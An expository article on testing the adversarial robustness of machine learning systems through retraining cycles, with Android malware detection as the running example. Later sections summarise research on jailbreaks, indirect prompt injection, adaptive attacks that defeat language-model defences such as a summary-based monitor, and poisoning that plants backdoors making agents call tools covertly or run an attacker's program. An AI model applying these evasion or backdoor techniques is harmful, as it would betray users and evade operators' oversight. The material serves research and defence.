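# Testing the adversarial robustness of machine learning systems through training, deployment, monitoring and retraining

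## How deployed models are trained, monitored and retrained

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning system to keep giving correct results when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Researchers usually measure it on one trained model by searching for inputs that the model gets wrong and counting how often the search succeeds. A test like this, in which neither the model's parameters nor its surroundings change, is a frozen-model evaluation.

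The operators of many deployed models collect new data, retrain and release new versions, and an attacker can interfere at each of these steps. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides a model's life into data management, learning, verification and deployment, and counts monitoring and updating as part of deployment. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) uses the same scheme to sort published reports from companies, and notes that in practice the stages overlap and feed back into one another. *AI Maintenance* (Chen and Das, 2023) draws the scheme as a loop in which operators clean the data before training, validate performance before deployment, and monitor the deployed model for signs that it needs new data. One pass through the loop is a retraining round.

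### A malware detector, month by month

Android malware detection is a convenient example because researchers have dated collections of apps going back to 2012 and malware authors try to evade detectors. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) simulates a detector that its operator updates every month.

The round begins with data collection. The first training set held 30,533 apps from 2012, a tenth of them malicious. Software reduces each app to a list of features, such as the permissions it requests, the restricted system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. New apps then arrive faster than people can inspect them. *DRMD* (2025), a paper on the same problem, cites an upper estimate of 10,000 apps submitted to the Google Play Store each day and estimates that an average company can review 80 samples a day by hand.

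Analysts therefore label only some of the new apps. In active learning, the detector ranks these apps by how uncertain its verdict is, and analysts label only the most uncertain ones. Chen and colleagues tried labelling 50 to 400 apps a month, where 50 was about 1% of the month's apps. They simulated the analysts using labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus engines, and assumed that its verdicts eventually settle on the correct label. The definition of malware also varies between data sets. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) used one collection that counts an app as malware if at least four engines flag it and another that requires at least ten, so an app with six flags is malware in the first and missing from the second. Labels also arrive late, and *ActDroid* (2024) shows that modelling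 choices that assume immediate labels can be misleading when the test includes the delay. *CITADEL* (2025) criticises earlier methods for assuming a continuous supply of labels.

Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors on the labelled apps. The trained model gives each app a score between 0 and 1, and the detector classifies the app as malicious if the score is 0.5 or above.

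Before release, the operator measures errors on apps that the model has not seen. If they are too high, the work goes back to training or to data collection. Two rates matter most. Suppose the test set holds 10,000 apps, 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign. The detector catches 900 of the malicious apps and misses 100, so its false negative rate is 100/1,000, or 10%. It also raises the alarm on 45 benign apps, a false positive rate of 45/9,000, or 0.5%. Many papers combine the two kinds of error in the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector:

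$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{1800}{1800 + 45 + 100} \approx 0.93$$

Here *TP* is the number of malicious apps caught, *FP* the number of benign apps wrongly flagged and *FN* the number of malicious apps missed. Because most apps are benign, even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. If 94% of 10,000 daily submissions were benign, the share Chen and colleagues give for the AndroZoo collection, a false positive rate of 0.5% would mean 47 false alarms a day.

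Operators freeze a model's parameters when they deploy it, and they rarely run it alone. At the security company FireEye, lists of known good and known bad items, hand-written rules and outside intelligence feeds catch some of the model's mistakes, according to *Churning Out Machine Learning Models* (Krisiloff, 2019). A new version may make mistakes that the old one did not, and Krisiloff considers tests on large stores of data necessary to catch them and update the lists. Rules that use the model's score may also need adjusting if the new version simply gives higher scores than the old one.

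Monitoring is harder than the release test because nobody yet knows the right answers for this month's apps. Operators watch for indirect signs, sometimes with a drift detector, which flags inputs or periods that no longer resemble the training data. *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) describes a common arrangement for retraining, in which new data accumulate in a buffer and the operator trains on them after a fixed interval or once performance falls below a threshold. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares a model that nobody retrains with one retrained at regular intervals and one retrained only when a drift detector fires. Retraining only when the detector fires can save training runs. In the running example, the operator retrains at regular intervals.

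### Why operators retrain

Deployed models are retrained mainly because of concept drift, which is change over time in the data a model receives or in how inputs relate to correct labels. Chen and colleagues trained a malware classifier on one year of apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months of simulated use. Without updates, a classifier missed 38% of malware on average over seven years. Monthly updates with the best earlier active-learning method reduced this to 14%, and their own method reduced it to 9%.

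Researchers disagree about what causes the drift. *DRMD* describes both benign and malicious apps as changing, because developers add features to benign apps and malware writers imitate benign software. Ghiani and colleagues hold that updates to legitimate apps typically have little effect on a detector, which implies that changes in malware do most of the damage. If they are right, attackers cause much of what an operator records as drift, and those attackers will respond to the next version of the detector too.

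New threats can also appear suddenly. In the simulation's June 2014 data, the detector missed every sample of a ransomware family named Mecor, which made up 47% of all the malware it missed. The selection rule chose some of these samples for labelling, and the F1 score rose from 0.83 in June to 0.94 in July. A simpler classifier with a different selection rule also missed Mecor. Its rule never chose a Mecor sample for labelling, so scheduled retraining did not help, and the classifier performed poorly for the rest of the year.

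Operators also retrain because they have found a better model. Chen and colleagues cut the false negative rate from 14.1% to 11.9% by replacing a linear classifier with a neural network that learns to place similar apps close together, while keeping the same budget of 200 labels a month and the same rule for choosing which apps to label. Operators can't make that kind of change through small adjustments to the old parameters. Krisiloff points out that the same is true when the features change, because incremental training works only if the old and new models take identical inputs.

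### Ways of retraining

The most thorough way to retrain a model is to train it from scratch on all the data, old and new, but this is also the most expensive. Sophos AI, the research team at the security company Sophos, estimates in *Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) that retraining twenty models every week at $2,000 a run would cost about two million dollars a year. The data also keep growing. Ghiani and colleagues cite a count by the AV-TEST Institute, a testing laboratory, of roughly 450,000 new malware samples a day.

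Fine-tuning is cheaper. The operator takes the existing parameters and continues training on recent data. Sophos AI fine-tuned a model on one month of files at a time, from April to July 2019. Each step improved its accuracy on newer files and reduced it on older ones. This loss is catastrophic forgetting, and it occurs because training on the new data overwrites parameters on which the old skill depended. Ghiani and colleagues measure it for each earlier batch of data *j* after update *k* as

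$$F_j^k = \max_{o<k} A_j^o - A_j^k$$

where *A* is accuracy on batch *j*. If some earlier version scored 95% on the April files and the current one scores 88%, forgetting on April is 7 points.

Chen and colleagues recommend continuing from the old parameters. This does not contradict Sophos AI, because they continued training on the whole training set with the new labels added, so the old apps were still included. They argue that continuing helps because a month's new labels may be less than 1% of the training set. Such a small share has little effect on a model trained from scratch, whereas a model that already fits the old apps makes its largest errors on the new ones and so learns mostly from those. With 200 labels a month, a plain neural network missed 19.7% of malware when they retrained it from scratch and 15.9% when they continued from the old parameters. But on apps from 2019 to 2021,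 with 400 labels a month, a scheme named CADE missed 29.8% after training from scratch and 43.1% after continued training.

Continual learning methods update a model with little or no access to old data while limiting forgetting. The simplest, called replay or rehearsal, stores a sample of old examples and mixes them into each update. In a second post, Sophos AI reports that doubling the fine-tuning set, with half of it drawn from past data, gave about the same accuracy as retraining from scratch. Training took twice as long as plain fine-tuning, while retraining from scratch took at least ten times as long. When the team kept the set at its old size and drew half of it from past files, the model still forgot some of those files and became less accurate on future ones.

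An operator who cannot keep old files, for privacy or storage reasons, can instead penalise changes to the parameters. Elastic weight consolidation does this selectively, by adding a term to the training loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

The weight $F_i$ estimates how much the old model's accuracy depends on parameter *i*, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the whole penalty. Sophos AI found the results only acceptable, and no combination of penalties clearly beat rehearsal alone. The team suspected that the method's mathematical assumptions don't hold for models as large as theirs.

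Online learning updates the model as each labelled app arrives, without a separate release, which shortens the round to hours or seconds. Some systems learn from their own predictions instead of human labels. Chen and colleagues mention one, DroidEvolver, and later work found that its wrong labels soon corrupted its own training, with no attacker involved.

### What an attacker can reach

| Step | What the operator does | What an attacker can touch |
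|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Gathers new apps | Submits apps made to influence training |
| Labelling | Chooses apps and assigns labels | Makes certain apps likely to be chosen; corrupts labels |
| Training | Fits or updates the parameters | Tampers with code, libraries or a supplier's model |
| Release test | Measures errors on unseen apps | Gets apps into the test set, if it comes from the same stream |
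| Deployment | Scores apps | Alters an app before submission; observes the verdicts |
| Monitoring and retraining decision | Watches inputs and performance | Sends traffic that hides a change or imitates one |

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a deployed model so that the model gets it wrong. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) formalizes this for a model with fixed parameters $\theta$ and an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The attacker looks for a similar input $x'$ for which the prediction $\hat{y}_\theta(x')$ differs from $y$. For malware, "similar" means that the altered app must still run and do its damage.

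In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data a model learns from, during collection, labelling or training, in order to change what the model later does. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out that an attacker does not need to control the labels, since anyone can submit files to the threat-intelligence platforms from which vendors collect samples. Chen and colleagues describe how this could work against their own detector. An attacker submits apps designed to make the detector uncertain, the selection rule passes them to analysts, and the analysts label them correctly. The apps can still shift the boundary between benign and malicious far enough to let other malware through. The researchers consider defence against this an open problem for every published active-learning scheme.

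A backdoor is a learned weakness that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In Chen and Liu's notation, with trigger $\Delta$ and target label *t*, the model satisfies $\hat{y}_\theta(x) = y$ on ordinary inputs and $\hat{y}_\theta(x + \Delta) = t$ on triggered ones. The attacker usually plants the backdoor through the training data and uses it after the model is released. The model passes an ordinary release test because the test apps do not contain the trigger.

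An evaluator testing any of these attacks has to specify what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want any wrong answer (untargeted) or one particular wrong answer (targeted). NIST also separates integrity attacks, which cause chosen errors, from availability attacks, which make the system useless to everyone, for instance by flooding it with false alarms.

A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the parameters. Testers assume this level of knowledge to examine the worst case. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be scores or just labels. Many attackers have partial knowledge, such as which features the detector uses. An attacker without access to the parameters can also train a surrogate model, use full knowledge of it to develop attacks, and try those attacks on the real target. A stolen copy of a detector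 matches the deployed model only until the next retraining, after which it can serve only as a surrogate.

The budget limits the attacker's means. For evasion, it is commonly a bound on the size of the change $\delta$ to the original input, written $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. The subscript *p* specifies the measure of size, such as the number of features changed or the largest single change. A black-box attacker may also face a limit on queries. For poisoning, the budget is the number or share of training examples the attacker controls, and that share depends on how the operator retrains. Suppose 10 of the 200 apps labeled in a month come from an attacker. They make up 5% of the training data if the operator fine-tunes on the new labels alone, 2.5% if the operator mixes in an equal number of old apps, and about 0.03% if the operator trains from scratch on the 2012 set plus the new labels.

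Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. In the earlier example, the detector caught 900 malicious apps. If an attacker modifies 200 of those and 60 get through, the attack success rate is 60/200, or 30%. The starting set matters because the detector already missed 10% of malware, so about 20 of 200 malicious apps picked at random would have got through unmodified. Robust accuracy, usually the main figure reported in a frozen-model evaluation, is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

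### Language-model products

Chatbots and coding assistants go through the same cycle, but their parts change at different speeds. Training a large language model takes so much time and money that its parameters rarely change. Without any training, the operator can edit the standing instructions that precede each conversation, the filters that screen requests and answers, and the documents from which the product retrieves text for the model to read. The attacks that NIST lists for such systems match the steps of the malware example fairly well. Poisoning enters through pre-training or fine-tuning data. Direct prompting, in which a user words a request to get around the model's safeguards, corresponds to evasion. In indirect prompt injection, which has no close counterpart in the malware detector, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads while doing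 a task for somebody else. Adding one document can thus change what the product does without changing any parameter, so a frozen-model evaluation of a chatbot has to hold the instructions, filters and retrieval data fixed as well, and its result applies only to that combination.

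## What a test of one frozen model measures and misses

The standard methods for testing a frozen model come from image classification, where it is easy to state how much an attacker may change. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a test set of 10,000. The tester limits how much each colour value in a photograph may change, attacks every photograph within that limit, and counts how many the trained model still classifies correctly.

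### The worst case within a limit

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote robust training as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

In the inner problem, the attacker takes an input $x$ with correct label $y$ and looks for the change $\delta$, within the allowed set $S$, that maximizes the loss $L$. The loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. In the outer problem, the trainer looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. A frozen-model evaluation includes only the inner problem, because $\theta$ stays fixed while the attacker searches for $\delta$.

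Testers usually report robust accuracy instead of the loss. For *n* test inputs it is

$$\text{RA}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_\theta(x_i+\delta) = y_i\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because of the minimum, an input scores 1 only if the model answers correctly for every allowed change. The subscript ∞ means the limit applies to the largest change in any single colour value. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, or 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which is small enough that the correct label should stay the same.

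Nobody can compute this minimum exactly for a large network. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. An attack tries only some of the allowed changes. If one works, the model has failed on that input, but if none does, a better attack might still succeed. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no allowed change can succeed. The gap between the two bounds is often large, but one five-layer network trained to be easy to verify has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%. That network classifies only 44.73% of unmodified photographs correctly.

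### Projected gradient descent

The most common attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. If the limit is 8, the attacker may change a colour value of 100 to anything between 92 and 108.

1. Start from a random point within the limit. Suppose the value starts at 103.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in that direction. With a step of 2, the value goes from 103 to 105.
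4. Project, which means returning any value that has left the allowed range to the nearest end of it. Two more steps would take the value to 109, and the projection sets it to 108.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then start again from another random point. The model fails on the photograph if any of the runs succeeds.

In symbols, with step size $\alpha$ and projection $\Pi$, one step is

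$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it nearly always reached about the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find inputs with much higher loss.

PGD can still fail badly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many failures to the attack's fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the computer rounds the gradient of this loss to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, and the model looks robust. When Croce and Hein divided one published model's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its answers, PGD found many more errors.

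Their replacement, Auto-PGD, begins with a step of twice the limit and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and continues from the best point found so far. They also proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

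Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack. Each attack runs only on the inputs that survived the ones before it:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn
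- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer
- Square Attack, which makes random changes, needs no gradients and may send the model 5,000 queries per input

They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. With a version that used slightly more computation, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and for 13 models it was more than 10 percentage points lower. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. Researchers are still improving its parts. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) describe a version of Auto-PGD that needs little computation and is almost as effective as the version that needs more.

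The RobustBench leaderboard ranks each model by its lowest robust accuracy under any known attack, whether AutoAttack or an attack designed for that model. The top-ranked model on CIFAR-10 is a network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024.

| Model | No attack | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
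| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| The same network with a neural ODE block, 2021 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The newest entries date from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the Bartoldson network first. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calls the MeanSparse version the most robust because he uses only the AutoAttack column.

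MeanSparse and the neural ODE block are additions to existing networks. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appears to raise robust accuracy by 1.6 points and the neural ODE block by 4.7. Other researchers then attacked each addition with methods that accounted for its design. Against those attacks, both modified networks did worse than the original networks.

To limit such errors, Croce and colleagues accept only models that give useful gradients, always return the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make the standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. The rules also exclude any model that changes from one query to the next.

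### Why the attack has to fit the defence

*PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on protecting language-model agents, gives separate names to two senses in which researchers call an attack "adaptive". A defence-adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. In an iterative-adaptive attack, the attacker tries an input, observes the result and revises the next attempt, possibly without knowing anything about the defence.

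The clearest evidence that both kinds matter comes from language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks (direct prompting attacks) and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed lists of known attack prompts or general-purpose search methods with little computing power.

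Nasr and colleagues used search procedures that propose prompts, score the results and use the scores to write better prompts. In one version a language model rewrites the most successful prompts, and in another, reinforcement learning also updates the attacking model's own parameters. Over 500 people took part in a separate attack competition. For most of the defences, the attack success rate exceeded 90%:

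- Two defences that help the model keep to the user's task, by marking trusted text or by repeating the request, went from as low as 1% on fixed prompts to above 95%.
- MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, went from 2% to 96%.
- Three of four filters that screen inputs for attacks let more than 90% through. The fourth let 71% through.

MELON, another of the 12, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the model tries to take the same actions in both runs. A search without knowledge of this design succeeded 76% of the time. When the attacker knew the design, the search found prompts that told the model to ignore the injected instructions if it was summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

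On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. Designing adaptive attacks against image defences has also taken expert work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) found that one language-model agent could break 13% of real published defences and a stronger one 21%. Models have improved a great deal since, so these rates are probably out of date.

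Even an adaptive attack tests a model only within the limit that the tester has stated. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to reject adversarial images, using attacks that limited the largest change to any one value. On CIFAR-10, new attacks under the same limit got about 57% of their adversarial images past this network, while an attack that instead limited the overall size of the change got about 96% past it. On STL-10, another image collection, the attacks under the original limit succeeded more often, at about 51% compared with about 38%.

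### The deployed system as a loop

Nasr and colleagues let the attacker move second, after the designer has fixed the defence. In a deployed system the operator can then move third by blocking an account or retraining, and the attacker can respond again. One way to write retraining round *t* is

$$a_t = R(h_{t-1}), \qquad D_t = C(N_t, a_t, \theta_{t-1}), \qquad \theta_t = U(\theta_{t-1}, D_t)$$

The attackers' inputs $a_t$ are a response *R* to $h_{t-1}$, everything they have observed of earlier versions. The operator uses a procedure *C* to collect and label the data $D_t$ from ordinary inputs $N_t$ and the attackers' inputs. The old parameters $\theta_{t-1}$ appear in the second equation because the old model helps decide which inputs analysts label. With the Mecor ransomware, for example, two detectors received the same apps but trained on different ones. The update *U* then produces the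 new parameters $\theta_t$. If a monitor decides when to retrain and has not triggered retraining, $\theta_t$ equals $\theta_{t-1}$.

A frozen-model evaluation takes $\theta_t$ out of this loop, which involves four assumptions.

*The parameters are fixed.* The result holds for one version. For the malware detector, it would need repeating every month.

The test photographs stay the same whatever the model does, so the test leaves out both poisoning, where an attacker influences what the model learns, and drift, where the data change over time. In the documentation for RobustBench, Croce and colleagues tested a network with 59.53% robust accuracy on photographs with heavy artificial fog. It classified 31.1% of them correctly, against 74.4% for an undefended network. Training against small worst-case changes helps on average across many kinds of image damage, but the more robust network would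 have coped far worse if the weather had turned foggy.

A test of one frozen model does not include monitoring. Square Attack may send the model 5,000 variations of one photograph. A deployed system could detect such a series and block the sender, in which case the test overstates the danger. But if a real attacker targets the monitor, the test does not cover the attack.

A test of one frozen model leaves out repairs, so a successful attack counts the same whether the operator would have fixed the weakness within an hour or left it for a year.

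### Goodfellow's case for models that change

Goodfellow (2019) argued in *A Research Agenda* that the first of these assumptions is a weakness when it holds in deployment. An attacker with no special skill can submit ordinary test images until the model gets one wrong, then submit that image repeatedly.

If the model's ordinary error rate is *r*, the attacker needs 1/*r* attempts on average to find a mistake. Over *m* attempts, the error rate under attack is about

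$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

If a model has an error rate of 2% and an attacker has 10,000 attempts, the attacker finds a mistake after about 50 images and repeats it for the remaining 9,950, so the model is wrong more than 99% of the time. To keep its error rate under attack to 5%, the model would need an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 10,000.

Robust accuracy does not measure this danger, because it averages over starting images that the attacker did not choose. The leading RobustBench model gets 6.32% of unmodified photographs wrong, so Goodfellow's attacker would need about 16 attempts, compared with about 19 against the undefended network, which gets 5.22% wrong. The robust model is slightly easier to exploit in this way, as Goodfellow predicted for models whose defence raises their ordinary error rate.

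Goodfellow also considered fixed models that answer partly at random or decline to answer. If a model answers partly at random, the attacker must estimate which inputs fail most often, but if the wrong answer is the most likely one for even one input, repeating that input produces errors at least half the time. Declining to answer lowers *r*, but the argument holds for any *r* above zero. He concluded that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" and called for models that keep changing during deployment. As a toy example, he proposed a model that remembers every input and declines to classify one it has seen before. Its error rate under the simple attack is no higher than *r*. He acknowledged that an attacker could get around it by adding noise to each copy, or by collecting many different mistakes on a private copy of the model. It would also decline to classify legitimate repeats, such as one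 email sent to two people.

How much the argument matters depends on the application. At a guarded door with face recognition, each failed attempt risks arrest, and the attacker needs a mistake involving one particular face. Someone trying to get a fake image past a detector can upload hundreds of candidates from anonymous accounts and use whichever one passes. Malware authors are often closer to the second case. The detector in the running example missed 10% of malware, so an author who can test samples freely would need about ten to find one that it misses.

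In the same article, Goodfellow raised a serious objection to models that keep changing, which is that training updates "can often ruin the model". A developer can evaluate a model thoroughly and then deploy it unchanged, but he knew of no way to verify in advance that a training procedure will keep producing reliable updates. A model that changes after every input would change before the tests described above could be completed, and an attacker who supplies some of those inputs would influence the changes.

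A model retrained monthly stays fixed long enough to test, but also long enough to exploit. Goodfellow's formula gives a rough idea of how often the model would need updating. Suppose each update removes the mistake the attacker has found but leaves the error rate at 2%. The updates hardly help if the attacker gets 10,000 attempts between them, and even with 100 attempts, the model would still be wrong about half the time. This is one reason Goodfellow suggested limiting how many queries each user can make. His argument shows that a fixed model that makes any errors can be exploited repeatedly, but not that retraining solves the problem, because a new version may keep the old mistake or add others.

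### What the frozen test is good for

A frozen test can be repeated. RobustBench runs AutoAttack independently of the people who submit a model, and anyone can download many of the models and check the results. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 46% for their CIFAR-10 model. After years of work on stronger attacks, RobustBench lists a model from their paper at 44.04% and the leader at 73.71%. Researchers can compare these results only because the photographs, the limit on how much an attack can change them, and the models have stayed the same.

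The test also assumes an attacker who knows everything about the model. If a well-designed attack with full knowledge fails within the limit, an attacker with less knowledge is unlikely to do better within the same limit. Tests of changing systems still include tests of frozen models. To find out whether an update made a detector easier to evade, an operator has to attack the old and new versions under the same conditions.

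### Critics of testing the model alone

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that assuming this strong attacker has distorted research. In their view, researchers neglect defences in the surrounding system because a defence has to protect an isolated model against someone with unlimited access. Their main example is a published attack on a hospital's software for detecting improper access to patient records. The attack assumes a doctor or nurse who has full knowledge of the detection model and knows at least 30% of a week's access requests, almost 25,000. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a physician would see about 140. They also point out that most attacks need a period of probing, which looks very different from normal use and which an operator can detect and stop.

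That last argument is strongest when people can reach the model only through the operator's own service. It is much weaker when attackers can buy the product and study it privately, or train a good surrogate for it, because the operator never sees the probing.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, ask whether a robust model is worth its cost. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that attacks do not fool the robust one, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then break even when

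$$A\,p = z$$

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 points of accuracy and still be the better choice. Actual losses are larger. Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.59 points. If the ordinary model is 96% accurate, about 8% of all inputs would have to be attacks before the robust model became the better choice. Raff and colleagues add that robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, which an operator has to repeat at every retraining. They advise most companies against robust training and recommend changing the surrounding system instead.

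The result depends heavily on assuming that all errors do equal harm. If an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the robust model does less total harm once more than about one input in 1,200 is an attack. Raff and colleagues accept that robust models can make sense in such cases, for example when a loan fraudster moves the money beyond the reach of the courts. Their calculation also overstates the robust model's benefit by assuming that attacks on it fail, when more than a quarter succeed against even the top model on RobustBench.

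### Why language models are harder to test

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models have made each part of a frozen-model test less certain. For an image classifier, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 and succeeds if the label is wrong. A chatbot accepts any text, so the attacker's input has no natural limit, and success means something like "harmful output", which people define differently. Gradients are also less useful for choosing words than for adjusting colours, and hand-written attacks still outperformed automated ones when the paper appeared.

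Testers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Some judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless. An attack that works on the target may also work on the judge, which then records it as a failure. If a defence filters its output with the same judge, it will get a perfect score even when it lets harmful answers through. Nasr and colleagues had similar problems with automated judges and checked all their successful attacks by hand.

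Rando and colleagues report opposing views that preventing one kind of behaviour in every context may be simpler than classifying every image correctly, and that several imperfect safeguards together may provide enough security in practice. They themselves recommend continuing to study narrow, well-defined problems alongside demonstrations of real harm, because researchers can measure progress on the narrow problems.

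An outside tester cannot be sure that a hosted model stayed frozen during a test unless the provider offers a fixed version of the whole system. Companies update hosted models without announcing it and add filters that outsiders cannot inspect. A researcher who repeats an attack a month later and gets a different result often cannot tell whether the model changed, a filter changed, or the first result was luck.

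## Testing training on data that keep arriving

A poisoning test needs a stated limit on the attacker, just as an evasion test does. The usual limit is a number of training examples. If $D$ is the training set without an attack and $D'$ is the one the operator actually trains on, the attacker may choose any $D'$ for which

$$|D \setminus D'| + |D' \setminus D| \le \tau$$

The left side is the number of examples removed plus the number added. The attack succeeds if a model trained on $D'$ gets a chosen input wrong. Limiting the number of changes makes sense for a dataset that somebody gathered once and checked. But the operator of a malware detector accepts new files every month from anyone who submits them, and cannot know how many come from an attacker or stop that number from growing.

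### How many poisoned samples an attacker needs

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker had already got bad examples into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to do this. Maintainers distribute many image collections as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains. In one of the two methods, the split-view attack, the attacker buys such a domain and serves a different image from the one the maintainers saw. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, the attack made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

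In a frontrunning attack, the attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before Wikipedia copies it into one of its regular snapshots, which many people use as training data. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the edit. Wikipedia copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out when it will copy each one.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a large clean data set did not protect language models from a small number of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which random words followed a trigger phrase, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents,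 but with 250 it worked on every model, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers often state the attacker's limit as a share of the training data, which makes a large clean data set look safer than it is.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A tester who assumed that an attacker could poison at most 0.001% of the text would have ruled out the attack on the small model but not on the large one, even though it worked on both. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. When Souly and colleagues raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, a given number of poisoned ones remained about as effective.

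Two studies from 2026 suggest that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) call a tool covertly. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor never reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when nearly half the data were poisoned. That success rate became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

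Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the initial training text, so the backdoor had to survive several later stages of clean training. In one run, the trigger was a rare string of characters. With 500,000 poisoned documents, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish, it did so on 1.4%. When the trigger was instead any file path containing a certain company's name, the largest number of documents gave a rate of 92.7%. A test that stops at 250 documents may therefore miss attacks that need more.

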